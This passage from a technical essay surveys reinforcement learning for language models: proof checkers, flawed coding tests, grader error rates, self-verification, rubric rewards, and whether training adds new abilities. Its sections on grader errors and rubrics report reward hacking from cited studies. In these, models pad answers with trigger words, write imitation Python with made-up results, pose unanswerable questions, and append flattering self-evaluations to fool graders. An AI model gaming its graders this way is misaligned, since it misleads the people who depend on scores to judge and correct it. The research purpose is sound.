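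Lean thus provided both the environment and the grader, but tasks were scarce because people have written far fewer problems in Lean than in ordinary language. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes how DeepMind trained a version of its Gemini model to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean. Experts translated about 2,500 problems by hand and wrote out their reasoning for about 50 of them. The model then produced more examples, and DeepMind kept those that AlphaProof could prove equivalent to a translation already known to be right. The translator eventually turned about a million problems into 80 million formal statements, with several versions of each problem.

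Many of the translations were wrong. On 50 representative problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the translator's first attempt was right only 60% of the time. This did little harm, because a mistranslated problem is still a definite mathematical statement. AlphaProof tried to prove some statements and disprove others, and Lean could check either kind of proof, so a mistranslation didn't make the score wrong. With expense reports, however, if a model writes the wrong total into the answer key, the grader will reward wrong reports.

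Practice took about 20 days on 4,000 of Google's AI chips, or 80,000 chip-days. Translating the problems took more, about 100,000 chip-days. At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five human contestants solved. Another DeepMind system solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal, and Google DeepMind (2024) announced it as the first AI result at silver-medal level. Each of AlphaProof's three solutions took two to three days of further practice on variants of the problem, far longer than contestants get. It solved neither of the combinatorics problems. The translator was correct on only 33% of combinatorics problems, compared with 81% in algebra, so AlphaProof's practice in combinatorics may have been poorer.

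The system still used a good deal of human material:

- about 300 billion tokens of public code and mathematical text for pretraining, which the network went through roughly 50 times;
- about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib, Lean's main library, for imitation;
- the million original problems and the experts' translations.

The Mathlib steps also made up 10% of every batch during reinforcement learning, and AlphaProof could use the library's theorems in its own proofs. For the Olympiad, experts translated the problems by hand. A perfect proof checker thus removed the need for people to grade proofs, and nearly all the need for them to write new ones, but it couldn't check whether a formal statement matched the original question.

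### Tests that fail good code and pass bad code

Programming has the next best graders, but they are much worse. Most large collections of software tasks reuse tests that a programmer wrote to check one particular fix. The usual check on these tests is that the fix passes and the original code fails. This shows that an agent can earn the reward, but not that it will do so only by fixing the problem.

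Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, used two leading models to check the tests in SWE-Gym, a collection of real GitHub issues for training agents. The models looked for tests that required something the task description never mentioned, such as a particular function name. The researchers counted an error only if an alternative fix that followed the description failed the tests. Of 2,001 tasks, 55% had at least one such error. The true figure may be somewhat lower, because two of the researchers checked 45 of the suspect requirements and agreed on only 33.

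These errors were most common in the tasks that looked hardest. In a sample of 512 tasks, tests rejected correct fixes in 74% of the tasks that a 9-billion-parameter base model never solved, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Adding one sentence to one task's description raised the model's successes from none to seven out of eight. Developers use a pass rate of zero to identify tasks that are too hard for a model, but it may often be the result of a bad test.

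False passes were common too. Of the 1,854 different patches that passed, at least 26% were wrong, and the researchers couldn't tell whether another 37% were correct. A typical wrong patch handled the reported case but broke related code that no test covered.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues then used GRPO to train the same model on audited and original task sets of equal size and difficulty. The model trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro than the one trained on the originals. Dropping the tasks the model never solved didn't bring the same gain. Those tasks rarely affect the weights, since all the rewards in a group are zero. Faulty tasks that a model sometimes solves are the harmful ones, because GRPO then rewards whichever fixes happen to match an unstated requirement. Extra tests that caught a quarter of the false passes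 made no detectable difference to the final scores.

SWE-Gym isn't unusual. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports that between 25% and 28.5% of the tasks it audited in SWE-bench Verified and R2E-Gym accept at least one wrong patch. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the original benchmark's 731 tasks.

Stricter tests help, but they can introduce new errors. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes a project that strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified and rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed. But the first version of the new tests tied 53 of the 500 tasks to details of the original programmer's fix, and people had to find and correct these cases by inspection.

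### How a small error rate can spoil most of the rewards

A grader that makes few errors can still reward more wrong expense reports than correct ones if the agent rarely succeeds. Suppose the agent gets 2% of its reports right, and the grader passes every correct report and 5% of the wrong ones. Of 1,000 attempts, 20 are correct and 980 are wrong. The grader passes the 20 correct reports and 49 of the wrong ones, so 71% of the 69 reports it rewards are wrong.

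In general, if p is the true pass rate, t the share of correct attempts that pass and f the share of wrong attempts that pass, then

share of rewarded attempts that are correct = tp / (tp + f(1 − p)).

With the same grader and a true pass rate of 50%, fewer than 5% of the rewarded reports are wrong. A grader's mistakes therefore do the most damage on hard tasks, where an agent has the most to learn.

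Even so, an agent could learn from this grader if its mistakes were random. A correct report always passes and a wrong one seldom does, so correct reports still earn more on average. By GRPO's formula, the average advantage of a correct report in a large group is about +7.0 with a perfect grader and +3.7 with this one, while wrong reports average slightly below zero in both cases. Training therefore still favours correct reports, but about half as strongly. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for a simplified model of GRPO. If errors are random, training improves accuracy when t is greater than f, though more slowly than with a perfect grader, and makes the model worse when t is less than f. The paper's experiments on Python tasks with artificial errors agreed with this result.

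Real graders don't make mistakes at random. Suppose the script never checks the project code, and that a wrong project code is the only error in the 49 wrong reports that pass. Reports with that error pass every time, so each gets the same +3.7 advantage as a correct report. Rad and colleagues also find that when several kinds of answer earn equal rewards, GRPO tends to converge on whichever was most common at the start. Here, reports with the wrong project code outnumber correct ones 49 to 20.

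This is a simple case of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the task was meant to require. The agent doesn't have to intend to cheat, and the term covers both deleting a failing test and drifting into a sloppy habit that the grader never penalizes. Reward hacking is a worse data-quality problem than ordinary mislabelling. If 5% of the labels in a fixed set of photographs are wrong, that share stays the same, but a model that generates its own data will produce more of whatever the grader wrongly rewards.

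*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of grader errors by planting them in a grader for decimal arithmetic. Random errors only delayed learning. Consistent false fails, where correct answers are marked wrong, also only delayed it, because the models learned to avoid whatever triggered them. Consistent false passes, where wrong answers are marked correct, did lasting damage. When the grader accepted answers that were merely close, nearly every wrong answer was passing by about step 50, and the models stopped improving. When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models added the word and levelled off below their potential. When the word was "python", their true scores fell almost to zero, because they began writing imitation Python code followed by a made-up result. The grader's error rate at the start of training didn't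 predict the outcome, and even a very low initial rate of false passes could lead to complete collapse.

These errors were artificial and easy to exploit. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang (2026) tested errors that occur naturally. One set of models practised on short programming tasks with the usual three or so tests each, and another on the same tasks with about a hundred different tests. The usual tests inflated the reward by 8.4 percentage points, and nearly half of the excess passes went to definitely wrong code. Yet after 400 steps the two sets of models differed by only 0.2 points on new tasks. The models had produced the wrong programs before training, and the share of those programs didn't grow. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and wrote single functions. An agent with a shell, hundreds of actions and a much longer training run has more opportunities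 to find a weakness, so this result is reassuring mainly about short runs.

### When a model checks no better than it generates

Much office work has no test and no recorded right answer. The hope is that a model could grade its own work, since checking an answer is often easier than producing one. For example, it is easier to check a completed sudoku than to solve it.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this into a measurable quantity, the generation–verification gap. Let J(f) be the average score of model f's answers. Now have a model g check those answers, and keep only the ones it approves. The gap is

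gap(f, g) = J(f after filtering by g) − J(f).

In self-improvement, f and g are the same model. Suppose it answers 40% of questions correctly, then checks its answers and approves 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. By the formula for rewarded attempts, about 57% of the approved answers are right, so the gap is 17 points and training on them should help. If it instead approves 60% of both, 40% of the approved answers are right, the same as without filtering, and the gap is zero. A model that makes an arithmetic mistake because it misunderstands a rule will probably misapply the rule again when it checks.

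Song and colleagues measured the gap in base models from several families. On factual questions, it was below one percentage point at every size from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. A model that doesn't know who wrote a book can't recognise the right name either. On small sudoku puzzles, only the largest models had a useful gap. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model solved 9% of the puzzles, and filtering by its own checks raised this by 17 points. The smaller Qwen2 models gained nothing and couldn't reliably check a sudoku, even though a program can do so in microseconds.

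With the most stable checking methods, the gap relative to the room for improvement grew with pretraining compute. Much of the ability to grade therefore comes from pretraining, so self-grading doesn't remove the need for it. The experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, with short answers and no tools. Current models are surely better checkers, but they also make subtler mistakes. When Song and colleagues kept the same checker and used a stronger model to generate answers, the gap shrank.

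The gap also shrank with self-improvement, falling almost to zero on school mathematics problems after two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. By then, a model was more likely to solve a problem in a single attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. Song and colleagues suggest that the models couldn't recognise rare correct answers, so training made them less likely to give those answers. R-Zero's self-grading by majority vote has the same weakness, and its votes became less accurate from round to round.

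Training the grader along with the agent might postpone this. In Sun and colleagues' system, one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model took turns as proposer, solver and grader, with a search tool in every role. The proposer got the highest reward when the grader passed about half of the solver's answers. With a frozen grader, this worked for two cycles. In the third, the proposer began writing questions that were extremely hard or had no answer. The grader scored the answers to these practically at random, so about half passed and the proposer got a high reward for useless questions. The solver stopped improving.

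When Sun and colleagues also trained the grader, rewarding it for matching reference scores, the agent kept improving for longer. It eventually overtook an agent trained on real questions with known answers, but then it too levelled off. In the third round, they added real questions to the grader's training, equal to only 1% of those the other agent had used. Each came with its true answer and a false one that another model had made up. This raised the agent's final accuracy above what self-generated data alone had achieved. The experiment covered a single small model answering factual questions, so the 1% figure may not apply more generally. But the result suggests that human data may be most useful for training the grader.

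*Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem. The researchers trained one model, the writer, to make claims that a document didn't support, and another, the detector, to catch them. The writer got a higher reward when the detector usually missed its claims. It learned to write true claims, which the detector rightly accepted and the system counted as misses. The researchers then required each claim to omit the known correct answer or to mention a name absent from the document. The writer switched to empty answers and refusals, so they had to penalize those too. Each fix relied on outside information or on somebody noticing the exploit, and the detector was itself first trained on examples labelled by people.

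### Rubrics for work without a single right answer

A good answer to a patient's question about chest pain can take many forms, so neither a test nor a known answer will do. A rubric divides the judgement into smaller ones. It might ask whether the answer recommends emergency care, mentions the warning signs and avoids naming a diagnosis. A model decides whether each criterion is met, and the reward is

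r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ,

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if not, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), of the data company Scale AI, used this method to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medicine and science. A stronger model wrote a separate rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each question, using a reference answer. In the best version, the grader read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating. Compared with training on a model's direct ratings without a rubric, this improved scores by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench (medical conversations with rubrics by physicians) and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond (difficult multiple-choice science questions).

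A further experiment on HealthBench compared sources of human guidance.

| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Reward from a model's direct rating | 23.9% |
| Reward from a model's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, with reference answers | 35.9% |

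Experts therefore may not need to write the rubrics if they supply good answers from which a model can write them. This saves some labour but still requires an expert's answer to each question. Imitating expert answers came last, so the answers were more useful for grading the model's attempts than as demonstrations.

The HealthBench gains call for some caution because GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, graded both the training and the results. Another team at Scale AI studied training with such a grader in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). They trained Qwen models with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, then had three leading models from different companies check the scores. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training grader newly marked as met and measured the share that all three checkers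 rejected.

| Grader in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of training with the weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, most of the apparent progress was false. On the untrained model's answers, the grader had wrongly credited only 10% of all criteria in medicine and 20% in science. Training then reinforced answers that exploited its errors, such as those that met only half of a two-part criterion. On HealthBench, the medical model trained with this grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the grader's score kept rising. The model trained with the stronger grader was still improving at the end.

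A better grader didn't fix the problems caused by incomplete rubrics. The three checkers compared the medical model's answers before and after training with GPT-OSS-120B. With the rubrics, they preferred the trained model on 86% of questions, but without them, they preferred the earlier model on 78%. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 9% depended on its being correct or leaving something out. The checkers are also models and may share some blind spots, although they agreed with medical and scientific experts about as well as experts agree with each other.

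Other researchers use rubrics alongside stricter graders. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reviews work in which combining exact checks for closed questions with rubrics for open ones did better than using either alone. It also describes rubrics that penalize bad reasoning in mathematics even when the final answer is right. Another method it covers, QuRL, draws its criteria from web pages, using human-written text in place of an expert's time.

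Rubrics let reinforcement learning be used in medicine, science and perhaps cases like the disputed €140 client dinner, but they have to be updated. A physician can list the facts an answer should contain far more easily than all the ways it might mislead, and some faults appear only after a model has trained against the list. Mahmoud and colleagues cite an earlier project in which models began adding long, favourable evaluations of their own answers, which could fool the grader. The developers had to write new criteria to counter this.

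## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities the base model lacked

Even a perfect grader can only reward successes that occur. If training raises the share of expense reports an agent files correctly from 2% to 90%, the agent has become far more reliable, but it may not have learned to do anything it couldn't do before. If reinforcement learning only makes existing successes more frequent, pretraining limits what agents can do, and extra tasks, environments and graders only bring them closer to that limit. If reinforcement learning can also add abilities, self-generated data could take an agent well past what it learned from human text.

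AlphaZero shows that reinforcement learning can add abilities in principle, but researchers dispute whether it does so in language models as developers currently train them.

### Measuring ability by repeated attempts

The usual test gives a model many attempts at each task, before and after training. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. With a pass rate of p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

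pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model with a 1% pass rate on a task has a pass@100 of 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Researchers don't know the true pass rate, so they estimate pass@k from n attempts at each task. They count the c successes and calculate the chance that a random k of the n attempts include at least one success. This chance is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. They then average the results over all the tasks.

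Training can raise this average at small k and lower it at large k. Suppose a model initially solves each of ten problems 10% of the time. After training, it solves six of them 90% of the time and never solves the other four. Its pass@1 has risen from 10% to 54%, but its pass@50 has fallen from over 99% to 60%. The untrained model has the higher pass@k from k = 9 onwards.

### The evidence for a ceiling

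*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on six mathematics benchmarks, before and after reinforcement learning. It also covered programming and visual mathematics, using starting models that had already been through post-training. The trained models did better with one attempt or a few, but the starting models commonly caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then pulled ahead. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts per problem.

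A base model could solve nearly all the AIME math problems that it could solve after reinforcement learning. For two of these problems, the trained model's solutions were about as probable under the base model as the base model's own most typical answers. In a separate training run, the pass rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. By contrast, training a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions raised the share of problems solved, whether the model was allowed few attempts or many.

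Yue and colleagues concluded that the reinforcement learning methods of the time did not produce new reasoning abilities, and that the base model's abilities limited those of the trained model. They thought longer training, better exploration or many steps of interaction with an environment might change this.

### ProRL and the tasks its starting model failed

The main contrary result is ProRL ("prolonged reinforcement learning"), which Liu, Diao and colleagues published in 2025. They argued that the ceiling appears mainly in subjects where the starting model is already well trained, and that reinforcement learning can go further on unfamiliar tasks if it runs long enough. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on tasks including mathematics, programming and logic puzzles. The model had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so it wasn't a base model.

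Liu, Diao and colleagues changed GRPO in several ways to keep the model exploring. They skipped tasks on which every attempt had the same result, and set separate limits on how far a token's probability could rise and fall in one step. They also periodically replaced the reference copy that restrains the model's drift, so the model could keep moving away from its starting point. They reported that the trained model always succeeded on some tasks that the starting model never solved, however many attempts it made.

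*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested this claim with up to 16,384 attempts per question. Four of its authors also co-wrote the ProRL paper.

| Puzzle | Starting model, one attempt | ProRL, one attempt | Starting model, many attempts | ProRL, many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 0% | 18% | 100% (k = 8,192) | 100% |
| Colouring a graph with 20 points | 0% | 88% | 90% (k = 4,096) | 100% |
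| Boxnet | 2% | 10% | 35% (k = 16,384) | 49% |
| Family relationships | 14% | 84% | 100% (k = 1,024) | 88% |
| Counting legs | 4% | 28% | 40% (k = 1,024) | 30% |

The starting model could solve the dice and colouring puzzles after all, though only very rarely. ProRL kept its lead on boxnet but fell behind on the last two puzzles. Across all the benchmarks, a later version of ProRL solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, and failed 175 that its starting model solved. Both models solved another 2,388. Losses outnumbered gains in all eight trained models in the study.

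### What a success in a thousand attempts is worth

These counts depend heavily on lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program choosing at random would find the right one within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time, and within 8,192 attempts almost always. At k = 8,192, ProRL solved 83% of the 2024 problems and its starting model solved 93%. The starting model may have done better only because its wrong answers were more scattered. Lucky guesses also affect the family relationship problems, where the answer is a word such as "aunt". If there were 20 equally likely words, 64 random guesses would include the right one 96% of the time, compared with the starting model's score of 86% at k = 64.

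Yue and colleagues had anticipated that the base model might guess correct answers, so they read some of its solutions. They found at least one answer with sound reasoning for 24 of 25 school mathematics problems that the model rarely got right. They found the same for five out of six of the hardest AIME problems it solved, leaving out one ambiguous case. The curves also crossed on programming problems, where guessing is hard because a program must pass a set of tests. Guessing therefore doesn't explain away their result, but it makes comparisons at several thousand attempts unreliable unless someone checks the reasoning.

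Some of the starting model's rare successes at graph colouring may have been accidents, since any valid colouring counts as correct. This weakens the case against ProRL's claim that reinforcement learning added a new ability. It also seems odd to say that the starting model already had the ability if it needed thousands of attempts to do what the trained model usually did on the first.

A language model gives every possible text some probability, so strictly speaking it could produce any answer. Even 8,192 failures in a row show only, with 95% confidence, that its pass rate is below about 0.037%. Whether a model "can" do something therefore depends on how many attempts are practical. A mathematician with a proof checker can run a thousand attempts and keep the one that works, but an employee can't submit a thousand versions of an expense report. Erdil and colleagues estimated that one attempt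 at a hard agent task costs $7.50. At that price, a thousand attempts would cost $7,500, and someone would still have to find the successful one.

Longer training doesn't reliably help. When Wu and colleagues followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through 300 steps of a different GRPO variant, its pass@256 on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. ProRL ran for much longer, but its progress levelled off at about 3,000 steps. *BroRL* (2025) reports that continuing from there with 16 attempts per task brought almost no improvement on logic puzzles, while switching to 512 attempts added more than 1.5 points. This makes sense because a model that solves a task 0.1% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in 512 attempts, but only about a 1.6% chance in 16.

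Loss of variety is part of the problem. On mathematics, ProRL raised average accuracy from 54.5% to 65.4% and roughly halved the entropy of the final answers, a measure of how widely they are spread. A narrower spread helps when the most common answer is right but hurts when it is wrong. When Yue and colleagues made a trained model's output as random as the base model's, the trained model still fell behind at large k, so loss of variety isn't the whole explanation.

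Reinforcement learning does not inevitably lower pass@k. Wu and colleagues prove that if training multiplied the probability of every correct answer to a question by the same factor, pass@k could not fall at any k. But in real training, all questions share one set of weights, so an update that helps with one question can hurt another. Real training also uses limited samples, which often miss rare solutions.

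### Reliability over many steps

For an agent, greater reliability can amount to a new ability. If a task has n independent steps and fails when any step goes wrong, an agent that gets each step right with probability q completes the task with probability q^n.

| Number of steps | q = 0.95 | q = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |
| 300 | 0.00002% | 5% |

On a 100-step task, an agent that completes each step 95% of the time would need 77 attempts to match the success rate of a single attempt by an agent that completes each step 99% of the time. On a 300-step task, even a thousand attempts would give the less reliable agent only a 0.02% chance of one success. If training raised an agent's per-step success rate from 95% to 99%, a test at k = 1,000 on the longer task would therefore appear to show a new ability, even though the agent could already do each step 95% of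 the time.

Agents can also undo many mistakes. If 5% of steps go wrong but the agent notices and repairs four out of five of these, only 1% of steps do lasting damage, and the agent is as reliable as one with q = 0.99. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found that better recovery accounts for much of the improvement. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, which had already been post-trained. They could score individual steps in two of their tasks: writing programs with feedback from tests, and FrozenLake, a game in which the player must cross a grid without falling into a hole.

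When the trained and untrained versions of the model faced the same situation, the trained one chose the better next step only 47% of the time in programming and 43% in FrozenLake. After the researchers inserted a wrong step, those figures rose to 67% and 66%. The trained model then solved 38.5% of the programming problems containing an inserted error, while the untrained model solved 22.9%.

Unlike Yue and colleagues' models, these trained agents stayed ahead of the untrained model as the number of attempts grew. Zhu and colleagues explain this with probabilities from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The untrained model gave the trained model's individual actions an average log-probability of −12.2, not far below the −10.3 it gave its own. But the log-probability of a complete successful rollout, including the reasoning, was about 228 higher under the trained model, which makes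 the rollout about e^228 times as probable after training. The untrained model could plausibly have taken each action, but it would almost never have produced the whole sequence.

An agent that relies on recovering from mistakes needs enough steps to do so. With a quarter of the usual number of steps, the trained model solved 29.2% of the programming problems in eight attempts, compared with 34.0% for the untrained model. With the full number, the trained model solved 59.0% and the untrained model 48.3%. Varying the step limit during training raised the trained model's score to 38.1% at the reduced limit and 61.2% at the full one. Recovery also doesn't help when a mistake can't be undone, such as sending a payment to the wrong account.

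Evidence from search agents is weaker. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 200 questions with a search tool. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. The wording of the second search depends on the result of the first, so repeated one-search attempts cannot replace it. With 64 attempts per question, the trained agent solved 81 of 100 such test questions and the untrained one solved 77. The paper presents this as a real expansion of ability, but the trained agent gained only five questions and lost one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

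Their comparison with imitation is more convincing. An agent trained to imitate ideal search records for the same 200 questions solved 73. Nine questions were solvable only by the agent trained with reinforcement learning, and one only by the imitator. Zhai and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mostly improved how the agent used what it retrieved and had less effect on what it searched for.

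### Experiments that control what the model already knew

Researchers can't tell which abilities a commercial model picked up in pretraining, because its training text is enormous and usually secret. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by pretraining their own small models, with 100 million parameters, on 10 billion tokens of computer-generated arithmetic word problems that took 2 to 10 operations to solve. They then trained the models with GRPO on problems of various lengths. They counted an answer as correct only if every reasoning step was right, which rules out lucky guesses.

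On problems as short as those in pretraining, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, as in Yue and colleagues' study. But training on longer problems, with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model sometimes solved, raised pass@128 on those problems. It also helped with problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. The largest gain was 42 points. Training on problems that were too easy or much too hard didn't have this effect.

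These results explain most of the disagreement. Pretraining covers standard mathematics and programming problems so thoroughly that reinforcement learning can add little at large k, but some of ProRL's puzzles were unfamiliar enough to the base model to leave room for improvement.

In a further experiment, models learned during pretraining to solve long problems in one setting, such as animals in a zoo, but saw only two-operation problems in a second setting, such as teachers in a school. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally. The models transferred their skill to the second setting, even on problems with 20 operations, when it had made up 1% of pretraining, but not when it had made up 0.1% or less.

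So pretraining must include the basic pieces but doesn't need to include long examples. That is encouraging for agents, because short explanations of how to fill in a form are easier to find than long demonstrations. But 1% of a training set of 10 trillion tokens is 100 billion tokens, far more than anyone has written about expense software. The experiment doesn't show whether a large model needs the same share or only a sufficient number of examples, whatever their share.

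Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, controlled which methods a model knew rather than which problems it had seen. They invented an arithmetic with 11 newly named numbers so that the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B couldn't simply rely on memory. Some problems gave a starting number and asked for the result of several operations, while others gave the result and asked for the starting number. The model learned by imitation to work forwards, backwards, or both ways, choosing at random. It then practised on longer problems with GRPO.

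Before reinforcement learning, all three versions got about 80% of short problems right. During reinforcement learning, accuracy on longer problems levelled off at about 60% for the version that knew only the forward method and about 50% for the one that knew only the backward method. The version that knew both exceeded 95%, because it learned to work forwards on the first type of problem and backwards on the second. Neither single-method version invented the method it lacked. These results show how much reinforcement learning can achieve just by choosing among methods a model already has. They don't show that it can't produce new methods, because the problems were artificial and the training took at most 1,000 steps.

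### Combining skills into new ones

A model can also gain an ability by combining skills it already has. An agent may be able to convert Swiss francs and split a bill between two projects, yet almost never do both correctly in the same report. If it succeeds once in 200 attempts, reinforcement learning can train it to do both reliably, and the agent can then use the combination as a single skill in more complicated tasks.

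Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested this with functions that change strings of letters, for example by rotating them or shifting each letter along the alphabet. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved combinations of functions that they had never seen and that the base model couldn't handle. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) uses the same task because it lets researchers control which functions and combinations a model has seen. With 21 functions, there are 21⁴, or about 194,000, possible chains of four, too many for a model to memorize individually.

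*OMEGA* (2025) reports the opposite for mathematics. Models practised two skills separately, often scoring more than 69% on each, but mostly failed problems that required both, probably because they had never practised combining them. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), which used tasks involving data structures such as arrays, practice on separate skills did not reliably carry over to combined tasks. Practice on combined tasks greatly improved performance on them and generally preserved or improved the separate skills.

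Combined tasks can be easy to produce. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins two existing mathematics problems so that solving the second requires the answer to the first. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs had 69% accuracy on chains of three problems, compared with 40% when trained on the original problems.

A model has to succeed occasionally before reinforcement learning can improve it. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a model trained with reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3% on chains of four string functions. A model that first imitated worked examples of combined functions started at about 40%, and reinforcement learning raised its score to 50%, using half as many training tokens as reinforcement learning alone. On an easier set of functions, reinforcement learning raised its score from 48% to 61%.

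Some combinations of skills are also harder to learn than others. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied the Countdown game, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Models first mastered solutions that split the work evenly between two smaller calculations. They learned long, lopsided chains later and remained unreliable on some types. Many office tasks are similarly long chains in which each step depends on the last.

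### Preparing a model with its own solutions

If reinforcement learning mostly selects and combines methods a model already knows, the model should benefit from learning more of them beforehand. Mid-training can teach these methods, and the model can write much of the training material itself. RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, tested this on the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2-3B. They used 64 approaches from the mathematician George Pólya's *How to Solve It*, such as working backwards or splitting a problem into simpler parts. Each prompt described one approach and gave four worked examples.

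The model wrote 128 solutions for each combination of question and approach. A program discarded those with wrong answers, and a separate reward model picked the remaining solution that best followed the approach. This produced up to 64 different solutions to each of about 7,100 school mathematics questions. The model learned to imitate these before starting GRPO.

| Training | Average pass@64 on six mathematics benchmarks |
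|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 46.3% |
| GRPO alone | 44.2% |
| Imitation of its own ordinary correct solutions, then GRPO | 45.7% |
| Imitation of 16 approaches per question, then GRPO | 48.1% |
| Imitation of 64 approaches per question, then GRPO | 47.6% |

GRPO alone reduced pass@64, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted, but preparing the model with varied solutions first more than reversed the loss. RRV and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. If a model gives its next token a probability of 1 − ε, one update changes that probability by an amount proportional to ε², which is 0.0001 when the probability is 99%. If the model divides its probability equally among N tokens, the change is proportional to (1/N)(1 − 1/N), or about 0.19 for four tokens. A model that spreads its probability over several continuations therefore changes much more in response to its scores.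 When one of its attempts fails, most of the probability taken from that attempt goes to the other reasonable continuations.

The model also mixed approaches more often after GRPO. It used more than one approach in 57% of its solutions to AIME problems, compared with 23% after mid-training alone. This evidence is only suggestive, because it rests on one solution to each of 30 problems, and a small OpenAI model identified the approaches.

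Varied solutions to the same questions helped more than additional questions did. Sixteen solutions to each of 463 questions worked about 7% better, in relative terms, than one solution to each of 7,408 questions. But when the varied solutions had wrong answers, the model did worse on every benchmark than with GRPO alone.

The model's own solutions worked better than the less varied solutions of QwQ-32B, a much larger reasoning model. Self-generated data can therefore replace some of the demonstrations that prepare a model for reinforcement learning. The training still relied on questions and correct answers from an existing collection, and on Pólya's account of how people solve problems.

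## What reinforcement learning does to a model's knowledge of facts

A model can find a method by trial and error because a rough version of a good method works some of the time, and practice can improve it. Many facts can't be found this way. A historical date, the dose of a drug or a company's internal rule could easily have been different, so a model usually can't derive it from what it already knows. Reinforcement learning is therefore least able to make up for a shortage of text that contains factual knowledge.

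### Why trial and error rarely finds an arbitrary fact

Suppose the expense software asks for a four-digit project code. The right code is 4071, but it doesn't appear on any screen or in any document that the agent can open. If all 10,000 codes look equally likely to the agent, the chance that at least one of 64 rollouts includes the right one is

1 − 0.9999^64 ≈ 0.64%.

In more than 99% of such groups, every report fails and the model learns nothing, not even to avoid the codes it has tried. Guessing the code once would take about 157 groups on average, or roughly 10,000 rollouts. At $7.50 per attempt, Erdil and colleagues' estimate for hard agent tasks, those rollouts would cost $75,000 to find a fact that one line in an email could supply.

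The information limit leads to a similar result. Picking one code out of 10,000 takes log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits, and a pass-or-fail score at this pass rate carries about 0.0015 bits on average.

Training could still teach the model the code eventually, since a single success among 64 rollouts gets a very large advantage. But learning one project's code wouldn't help with the next, whereas an agent that learns to convert Swiss francs can do so on every later trip. For a company with a thousand unrelated project codes, training would take about ten million rollouts, nearly twice as many as in R1-Zero's entire training.

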